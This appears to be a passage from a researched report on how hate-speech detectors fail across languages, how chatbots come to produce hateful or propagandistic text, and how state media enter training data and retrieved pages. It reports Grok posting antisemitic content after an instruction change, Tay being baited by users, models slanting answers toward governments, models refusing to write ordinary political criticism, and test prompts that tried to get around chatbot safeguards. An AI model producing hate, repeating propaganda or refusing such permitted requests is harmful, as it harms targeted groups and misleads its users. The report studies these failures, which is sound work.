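| Word list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, so ordinary posts would produce far fewer false positives. To separate a system's ability from its threshold, Sabadin and colleagues also measured its AUC, the probability that it would score a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. They compared the AUC with the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same sentences, averaged over hateful and harmless ones.

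The systems scored reliably lower than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. PolyGuard scored 0.87 in English, where native speakers scored 0.99, but only 0.59 in Arabic, where they scored 0.86. Three of the four exceptions were in French. The French annotators had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful, so the human score the systems had to match was unusually low.

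The larger Qwen3Guard had an average AUC of 0.81 in nine of the eleven languages, compared with 0.65 for the smaller one. In Arabic, AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages was therefore wider with the larger model. None of the eleven is a truly low-resource language, so the differences could be larger elsewhere, including in the languages of Myanmar and Ethiopia, where missed incitement has had grave consequences.

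The comparison shows that these downloadable systems fall short of people on this test, but it doesn't show that every commercial detector does. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were built to judge requests to a chatbot under broad safety rules, not to moderate social media. The test sentences are also artificial, and the implicit hate in each language comes from only about 20 templates.

### Do the two failures share a cause?

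Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and under-protection, often treated as separate problems, both occur because detectors judge a message by its words and not by what it does. A detector that looks for slurs will flag a friend's affectionate use of one and miss an attack that contains none. They add that more data cannot fully solve the problem, because detectors misread African American English even though English has more labelled data than any other language.

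Good evidence supports this for group names and slurs. The word list caught implicit hate largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false positives. Without a filter for very common words, the list missed less English hate (46% instead of 61%) but flagged more harmless sentences (70% instead of 53%). The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues tested made both kinds of error about LGBTQIA+ people. The AfriHate paper, which presents a collection of labelled posts in fifteen African languages, likewise describes platforms that leave some abuse unmoderated and censor harmless posts because of single words.

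Although the two failures share a cause, the word list and the toxicity classifier mostly silence some language communities and leave others unprotected. With the word list, languages with more false positives tended to have fewer missed attacks (a rank correlation of −0.91). The list contains many English words and flags a lot of harmless English, but it matches few Arabic words and misses all the implicit hate. The toxicity classifier showed a similar trade-off (−0.73), because it gave higher scores in some languages than in others but used the same threshold for all.

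PolyGuard is the main example of a detector with both failures in the same language. It flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more implicit hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. But the evidence on false positives is weak. The gap between the languages with the highest and lowest false-positive rates was 12.3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6. Even if ten languages had the same true error rate of 10%, testing each on 100 independent sentences would produce an average gap of about nine points between the best and worst results.

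Poor understanding of a language is a separate cause. The larger Qwen3Guard distinguishes counter-speech from implicit hate fairly well in Spanish, with an AUC of 0.81, but ranks sentences in Latin-script Hindi little better than chance. A model that relied only on offensive words should have trouble in both languages, so it is more likely that the training data included too little Hindi written this way for the model to understand the sentences. More Hindi text might fix that, whereas more tweets collected by searching for slurs would probably strengthen the wrong associations in English.

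A false positive harms the author of a post, while a missed attack harms its target, who often belongs to a different group. A false positive rate for Black authors therefore does not measure how much anti-Black abuse a detector misses. Reporting only one kind of error can even make the worst system look the fairest. For example, the word list wrongly flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script and the test sentences are in Latin letters, so it could not recognise any of their words.

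## How models come to produce hateful text

A language model trained on web text learns partly from hateful posts, because the filters described earlier remove only some of them. Whether the model writes anything hateful depends on its training text, post-training, instructions and any other text it receives with the question.

### From training text to output

Hateful text is a small part of most training sets, but a model does not produce it at a constant rate. The wording of a prompt can make hateful continuations much more likely. Suppose that one training document in 1,000 comes from a hateful forum, and that a certain phrase is 200 times as common there as elsewhere. The odds that a text with this phrase comes from the forum are then

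(1/999) × 200 ≈ 0.2,

which is a probability of about 17%. A model that has learned these patterns will continue the phrase in the forum's style about one time in six, although 99.9% of its training documents came from elsewhere.

An early test of this tendency, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), used 100,000 snippets of web text as prompts. It sampled 25 continuations of each and measured how often at least one was toxic. If 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

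Post-training lowers these probabilities. The objective given earlier rewards answers that raters like and penalises departures from the original model π₀. The model that maximises it is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Post-training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends on the answer's score r. The factor can be tiny but never zero. Suppose that 5% of the original model's answers to a question are hateful, and that their low score divides the odds of a hateful answer by 150. About one in 2,850 of the post-trained model's answers will then be hateful. If a different prompt raises the original share to 50% and the scores stay the same, the rate rises to about one in 150.

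Real training only approximates this formula, but research on the inside of models supports the same conclusion. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which post-training bypassed but did not erase the mechanism that produces toxic text, and in which later training for other purposes accidentally weakened the protection.

### Does hate increase with the size of a dataset?

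Some builders of very large datasets have argued that size makes up for poor quality. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested this claim on two versions of LAION, the collection of captioned web pictures that Stable Diffusion was trained on. Both versions come from Common Crawl, and LAION-400M has 400 million pairs of pictures and captions while LAION-2B-en has 2.32 billion.

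The researchers sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. They ran the captions through Pysentimiento, a program that estimates the probability that a text is hateful, that it targets particular people and that it is aggressive. Their Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions for which at least one of these probabilities exceeds a threshold t:

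HCR(t) = 100 × (captions with max(p_hateful, p_targeted, p_aggressive) > t) / (all captions sampled).

At t = 0.5, the rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset (about 30 captions in 10,000) and 0.344% in the larger one (about 34 in 10,000), an increase of about 15%. The paper's summary gives a more cautious figure of nearly 12%, based on the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset (0.304%) and the bottom of the margin for the larger one (0.341%). The number of flagged captions rose from roughly 1.2 million to 8 million, mostly because the larger dataset was nearly six times the size of the smaller one.

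The difference in rates is too large to be chance, but size cannot be its direct cause, because a random fifth of LAION-2B-en would have about the same rate as the whole. The dataset's 128 files are each much smaller than LAION-400M, yet the audit found that their rates cluster around 0.344%. The difference must therefore come from how LAION's builders selected the pairs. For the larger dataset, they lowered the minimum score for how well a caption matches its picture from 0.30 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, and also suggest that the larger dataset drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. Developers who want more data may well tend to relax their standards, but establishing a "scaling law" would take measurements at many sizes, not just two, and preferably from several projects.

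The detector is another source of doubt. It learned to recognise racism and misogyny, but some of the captions it flags are pornographic. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same datasets, compared the detector's results with those of LAION's own filter for unsafe pictures. The detector flagged 6.25% of captions as hateful when the filter had marked the picture as unsafe, and 0.24% when it had not. A rise in pornography could therefore account for part of the rise in the Hate Content Rate. The paper recommends repeating the audit with other detectors. Its figures also show that a filter that checks only pictures would leave in roughly two-thirds of the captions flagged as hateful, because few pictures count as unsafe.

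### The face test

The first audit also examined whether the larger dataset produced worse models by comparing two image-recognition models of the same design, one trained on each dataset. These models measure how closely a picture matches a caption, much as the similarity models described earlier match CVs to jobs. The researchers used 597 standardised portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender. Each model chose one of eight captions for each portrait. One was "a photo of a human being", and the others named an animal or ape, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person. The table also includes a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million of its own picture-caption pairs.

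| Training data | All faces labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |
| OpenAI's dataset | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |

The low figures for "human being" probably reflect the choice of captions, since people rarely describe a portrait that way. In *DataComp* (2023), a project that compared ways of filtering web-scraped pictures, models classified at most 0.1% of the faces in any group as non-human. Its captions included descriptions of race and gender, which fit a portrait much better.

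The results for "criminal" are harder to dismiss, because the portraits and captions were the same for both LAION models. But this is one pair of models, and they differed in more than their datasets. Judging by its file name, the LAION-2B-en model was trained on about 32 billion examples, counting repeats, while the other was trained on about 13 billion. The audit also did not trace the label back to hateful captions. Police photographs with neutral captions could teach a model the same association, and a hate-speech filter would not remove them.

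### When toxic training data helped

Removing all hateful text from pretraining data has drawbacks. Blocklists also delete writing by minorities, and a model that has seen little abuse may be worse at recognising it. Li and colleagues tested another objection, that some toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to remove afterwards.

Their reasoning concerns how a network represents concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the network's internal values. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If v_i is the direction of concept i, with length 1, its overlap with the others is

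E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|.

The overlap between a concept's direction in a model and the directions of other concepts is 0 if it is perpendicular to all of them and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy network, a rare pattern overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as researchers added examples of it. If toxicity behaves in the same way, a developer cannot suppress it in a model trained on very little toxic text without disturbing unrelated concepts.

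For a more realistic test, the team trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each training set, and the sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The team trained each version twice.

They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was an instruction to be respectful. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering finds the direction associated with toxicity in the model's internal values and shifts them away from it while the model generates text. The first number in each table cell is the average toxicity (from 0 to 100) of continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority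 groups. The second is the same average for prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| Instruction | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.6 / 7.1 |

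Before treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after every treatment, though only slightly after supervised fine-tuning. With steering, the benefit of including 4chan data was greatest when it made up about 10% of the training data and shrank beyond that.

Strong steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The average loss of the 4chan version rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which is equivalent to choosing the next token from about 25 equally likely options instead of 14. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65.

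Developers therefore have good reason to test their filters instead of assuming that stricter is better. But the result is weak evidence about how much toxic text a large model should learn from, because OLMo-1B is tiny by current standards and learned from very little text. The study also didn't compare 4chan with the same amount of harmless forum chat, so some of the benefit may come from adding informal language. Writing that quotes hate to criticise it might teach the concept just as well. The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, which has the faults described in the previous section. The benefit also appears only after treatment, so anyone who used the untreated model would get the more toxic one.

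### Grok in July 2025

A chatbot can start producing hateful text without any retraining. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and associated Jewish surnames with "anti-white" activism. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had changed Grok's instructions over the preceding holiday weekend. Under the new instructions, Grok was to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

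xAI took Grok offline and apologised. In a statement quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*, it blamed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that had unexpectedly brought back "a set of deprecated instructions". According to the company, these were active for 16 hours and left Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones. They led it to mirror the tone and context of those posts, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains. xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

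The timing supports xAI's account of what triggered the posts, which appeared within a day of the update. xAI also says it fixed the problem by removing instructions, not by retraining the model. But the trigger is only part of the explanation, and xAI's statement was too quick to rule out the language model as a cause. Instructions and surrounding posts change how likely a hateful answer is, as the forum example shows, but training determines how the model responds to them. An instruction to match the tone of a conversation doesn't mention Hitler or Jewish surnames. Grok may have picked these up from the posts it was answering or learned the association in training, which, according to an expert quoted by Czopek, included posts from X. Better post-training might also have kept it from joining in, whatever its instructions were.

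To separate these causes, xAI could run the same model without the outdated instructions, then restore them but use harmless posts as input. It could also give the original instructions and posts to a model trained on different data. Outsiders cannot do all of this, because xAI has published Grok's instructions but, as The Decoder points out, little about its training data or alignment methods. In the revised instructions, xAI still told Grok not to shy away from well-supported politically incorrect claims, so it evidently did not think this line alone had caused Grok's hateful output.

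In other incidents, a single cause is easier to identify. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, which is plausible because neither the training data nor the users' questions would explain why one subject suddenly appeared in unrelated replies. Users' input was the more obvious trigger for Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. Twitter users baited Tay into praising Hitler less than 24 hours after its release, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

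A later case is less well documented. In March 2026, X was investigating racist posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts, according to a Sky News report cited in *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (Reuters, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the accompanying video. The users' prompts do not explain why Grok complied with them.

### Hateful output across languages

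Post-training protects some languages better than others. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, note that most of the human preference data used in post-training covers a few languages with plenty of text. They also cite a test with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, in which toxicity tended to be higher in larger models and in languages with less text.

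In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) tested six models in languages used in Singapore, including Singlish, a local vernacular related to English. They gave the models between 1,581 and 2,563 hateful remarks in each language and counted how often the replies were hateful too.

| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLM | 2.9% | 8.8% | 7.5% | 1.2% | 14.6% |
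| Mistral | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| SEA-LION | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Five of the six models did worst in Malay or Tamil, but the gaps varied widely. Developers had tuned both SeaLLM and SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages, yet SeaLLM's rate of hateful replies in Tamil was more than a hundred times SEA-LION's. More text in a language evidently does not guarantee safer answers in it. GPT-4o mini judged all the replies, including its own, and may have missed more hate in Tamil than in English. All six models are now old, and most are small.

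Newer models still differ widely in safety. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 18 languages and reported safety scores ranging from 77.5% for GPT-5.2 to 46.0% for Grok 4.1 Fast. These scores cover many kinds of harm besides hate, and the 18 languages do not include Malay, Tamil or Persian.

A chatbot can also accept a hateful premise without adding hateful content. In March 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 eight questions about the Iran war. According to ADL's *Lost in Translation*, all four rejected antisemitic ideas less clearly in Persian than in English. One question used a common Persian insult that means "Jewlike". Gemini called the term an antisemitic trope in English, but its Persian answers mostly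 discussed national interests and strategy.

ADL suggests that Persian text often contains the insult and seldom criticises it, so the models reproduce ordinary usage. This explanation fits how pretraining works, but ADL did not examine any training data. Its evidence is also thin. It analysed the Persian answers in machine translation, and a native speaker checked only 20 responses. It reports 800 answers, but a design with four models, eight questions, two languages and ten repetitions would give 640.

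Neither these tests nor the ones companies publish estimate how often people encounter hateful answers in ordinary use. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran the model without its outer safeguards on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. On requests that combined hateful text and pictures, Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant. A realistic estimate would require a random sample of conversations in each language, like the random tweets in *HATEDAY*. For the major chatbots, only the companies have the records to draw such a sample.

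## How propaganda and gaps in coverage enter chatbot answers

ADL suggested that chatbots handled a Persian insult badly because most Persian text uses it without comment. Political claims can spread in the same way, and a government can promote its own by publishing its account of events in bulk and suppressing others. A chatbot may then repeat those claims because the model learned them in training or because the chatbot found them on a page it retrieved while answering.

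If x is the question, d the retrieved documents and θ the model's weights, the answer y comes from the distribution

P(y | x, d, θ).

Propaganda in the training data changes the model's parameters (θ), so it can affect answers even when the chatbot doesn't search the web. Blocking the source website after training does not undo this. Propaganda on the live web changes the documents the chatbot retrieves (d), and blocking the website helps until the same text appears elsewhere. To measure the two effects separately, researchers have to change one source and hold the other fixed. In most audits of finished chatbots they can't, because outsiders don't control the training data or, in many cases, the search.

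### Chinese state media in a training set

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how propaganda enters chatbot answers through training data. It consists of six linked studies, most of them about China.

The researchers began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these texts, which they call state-coordinated media, with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set derived from Common Crawl. They counted every five-word sequence in each document, applied the similarity formula given earlier for CVs and job descriptions, and treated a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 500 distinct sequences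 each would need to share 100 of them, which is hard to do without copying.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3.28% and 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

The share within a topic follows from the overall share:

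P(state | topic) = P(state) × P(topic | state) / P(topic).

For the keyword with the highest share, state-coordinated documents must mention the topic about 15 times as often as Chinese web documents in general. The share within the topic matters more for a chatbot's answers, because a model learns how to continue a sentence about the party leadership mainly from other sentences about the party leadership. Suppose a million documents include 10,000 on this subject, and 2,400 of those repeat government scripts. A developer who checks a random sample of the million will find state-coordinated text in one document in 60 and may think it negligible, but a user who asks about the leadership will get an answer based on text that is nearly a quarter scripted. The rest is not independent either, because censors have removed much of the criticism.

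Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Removing those sites from the training data would therefore leave most of the copies in place.

Waight and colleagues also note that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one. This comparison is lopsided because it counts copies of state-coordinated text anywhere on the web but Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers looked for copies of both, the ratio was 12 to one. Developers also often add Wikipedia separately and train on it several times, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.

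### Memorised phrases and added training

To test whether companies filter such text out before training, Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of each phrase and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the real ending. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the companies' training data, but it doesn't show how they affected the models' answers on politics.

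Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete far more of the phrases. Part of this increase may come from changes in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the team's website, the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, while the team kept the older models' original answers. Comparing state-coordinated with ordinary phrases within each model avoids this problem, and the newer models gave the same result as the older ones in that comparison.

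To test cause and effect, the team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose training data had included very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third on general Chinese web text. All the versions then went through the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's, and picked the answer in each pair that was more favourable to the Chinese government.

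If the extra training had made no difference, each version would have won about half of these comparisons. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model won almost 80%. The other two kinds of text also moved answers in the government's favour, but less. The researchers then asked the original model and the versions trained on 64,000 documents, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on general web text said yes. The model trained on unscripted news said no and described a hybrid system, while the model trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

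The win rate measures how often the answers shifted, not how far. The effect was also probably stronger than it would be in a commercial model. Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that a few thousand articles made up much of its Chinese-language training text about Chinese politics, and the text used last in training influences a model most. Waight and colleagues acknowledge both points, and they repeated the experiment with the later Llama 3.1. The experiment shows that scripted news can slant a model, but not how much of the slant in ChatGPT or Claude comes from scripted news.

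The slant was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese. It also had some effect in English. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each had come from. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

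A language model judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which is consistent with the favourable coverage of both countries in Chinese state media.

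To include questions that people actually ask, the team repeated the test with 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and the team found the same pattern. In a wider sample of political prompts from Chinese-speaking WildChat users, only 30% were requests for information or an opinion. Half were requests for ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, so some of the slant presumably reaches readers who never used the chatbot.

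A gap between languages does not show which answer is more accurate, because English text has slants of its own. Nor does it measure a model's overall bias. *Model Audit*, another page on the team's website, covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and all nine were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had a small gap (the Chinese answer was more favourable in 59% of comparisons) because its English answers already strongly favoured the government. A company could also close the gap by secretly translating every question into English, but that would leave governments' influence on the English text in place.

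### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state media cause these gaps, the pattern should appear in other countries where the government controls the press. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, which excludes languages such as English and Spanish, where no single government dominates what people write. They put about 134 questions on each country to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

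In countries where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to those in power than answers in English. In the freest countries, the answers differed little between languages, or were slightly more critical in the national language. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the rerun with newer models.

A correlation between countries does not show what causes it. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ in wealth and in how much text they put online, and developers may put less work into post-training for their languages. To test whether models are simply more flattering in some languages, the researchers asked about China and the United States in the same 37 languages. The pattern did not appear, which ruled out that explanation. They say that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but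 that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. That seems fair, though the evidence is much stronger for China, where they could trace the text, than for the other countries.

Refusals add some uncertainty to the newer results. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. The team left these questions out, whereas the original study sent refusals to the judge like any other answer. Refused questions are probably among the most sensitive, so leaving them out could change the result in either direction.

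A model that has not absorbed a government's propaganda can still favour that government by refusing to criticise it. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten models for political criticism such as protest flyers. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries, although the testers were in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal law or the offence of insulting the monarch. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. Those two presumably also learned from web text, so post-training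 is a more likely cause of the refusals than the amount of state media in the training data. If so, developers could correct the problem without changing that data.

Propaganda can enter chatbot answers without any government targeting chatbots. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. Chinese officials wrote the scripts with newspaper readers in mind. Accurate official information can spread in the same way, and a smaller test by Waight and colleagues on national vaccination schedules suggests that health authorities also shape what models say.

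### State media in web crawls

Paywalls and blocks on crawlers keep much independent journalism out of training sets, while state media are usually free to read. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured the result in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracting 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from the training sets FineWeb and FineWeb2. "State media" here includes any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. A public database, State Media Monitor, classifies the outlets as editorially controlled, like Russia's RT, or independent, like the BBC.

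Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. But all state media made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, with a peak of about 0.6% in early 2017. Controlled outlets' share of all English pages therefore rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%, while the share from other state media fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
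|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the crawl grew only slightly, while independent outlets' share nearly disappeared. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. From late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold as publishers blocked crawlers.

The 93% excludes private newspapers and broadcasters, which produce most of the news in countries such as the United States, so it is not a share of all news. The "controlled" label also does not mean that an outlet's reporting is false, and it covers Al Jazeera and the public broadcasters of Singapore and South Africa. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, although the database had only just reclassified the American government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, as controlled.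 With labels from 2022, the rise is still very large, from 33% to 82%.

State media make up much more of the text in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and controlled outlets account for nearly 60% of those pages in both languages. The controlled group includes Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe, which the American government funds, so some of these pages may well criticise the authorities in Beijing or Minsk. A high share of state media is a warning sign only when governments control the outlets. In Māori and Scottish Gaelic, state media supply more than 6% of pages, all from independent public broadcasters.

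The audit's figure for Chinese is 0.2%, compared with 1.64% in CulturaX. The two studies used different training sets and definitions, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, whereas Waight and colleagues also found copies elsewhere. The audit may also understate the influence of state media in other languages.

### Changing only what the model retrieves

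Li and colleagues also tested the retrieval route by itself. They asked four models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using the languages of the countries that claim the territories. Before each answer, a search program supplied the articles most similar to the question from a chosen collection. The models' weights stayed the same, so any change in the answers came from the articles.

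In one version, each question came with articles only from the country whose language it was in, so a question in Russian came with Russian state media. Answers then shifted towards that country's claims. The researchers measured the bias by comparing how often answers agreed with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls a territory and in the languages of its rivals. If the rates were 80% and 40%, the relative difference would be 100%. For two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, the difference exceeded 100% when the articles were in English. Articles in the country's own language had a weaker effect. English-language state media, which governments use to address foreign readers, may take a harder line on territory, or models may follow English documents more readily. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

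When the search drew on state media from all the claimants, the answers became more consistent across languages, but their agreement with Wikipedia, the study's standard for accuracy, fell more than in any other version. Wikipedia is a debatable standard for a territory whose ownership is in dispute, and answers that draw on sources from both sides may differ from it for good reason.

The models were all from 2024, and real search engines don't return only state media. The version with a single country's articles is most realistic for a language whose news comes mostly from one government.

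### The Pravda network

The best-known case of propaganda that may be aimed at chatbots is Russia's Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper. Its roughly 150 websites, launched from April 2022 onwards, republish material from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them; the main English site averaged 955 visitors a month. The organisation therefore suspected that the network was meant for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing material in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it.

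NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the Moscow-based network had spread. Its report *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) found that the chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time. Six of the ten, for example, accepted the premise of the question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Ukraine's president had not banned Trump's social media platform.

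A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and got a much lower figure (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 450 from ten chatbots | 416 from four chatbots |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in an innocent, a leading and a malign version | 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims |
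| What counted as repeating | Stating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| Repeated the claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8% |

The prompts and the scoring explain much of the difference. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a propagandist asking for help writing falsehoods, and some included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. If chatbots repeated a claim in 10% of answers to innocent questions, 30% of answers to leading ones and 60% of answers to malign ones, the overall rate would be 33%, but people asking innocent questions would get the claim only 10% of the time. NewsGuard also counted an answer that repeated a claim as misinformation even if it advised caution. Alyukov and colleagues would usually have counted the same answer as not supporting the claim. About ten answers in their test cited Pravda as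 one side of "conflicting reports". They scored these answers as harmless, but a reader might not see them that way.

The results also depend on which chatbots each team tested. According to the published rates, Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported disinformation, and Copilot produced nearly all the links to Pravda. The six chatbots that only NewsGuard tested may have done worse than the four that both teams tested.

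The two tests differ much less on links to Pravda than on repetition of its claims. Both found that search sometimes led chatbots to the network's pages. NewsGuard overstated the problem when it wrote that 3.6 million propaganda articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", since its own audit found links to only 92 articles. It also has a commercial interest in the problem, as NewsGuard (2025) launched a service to protect AI companies from foreign propaganda within days of the report.

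### Data voids

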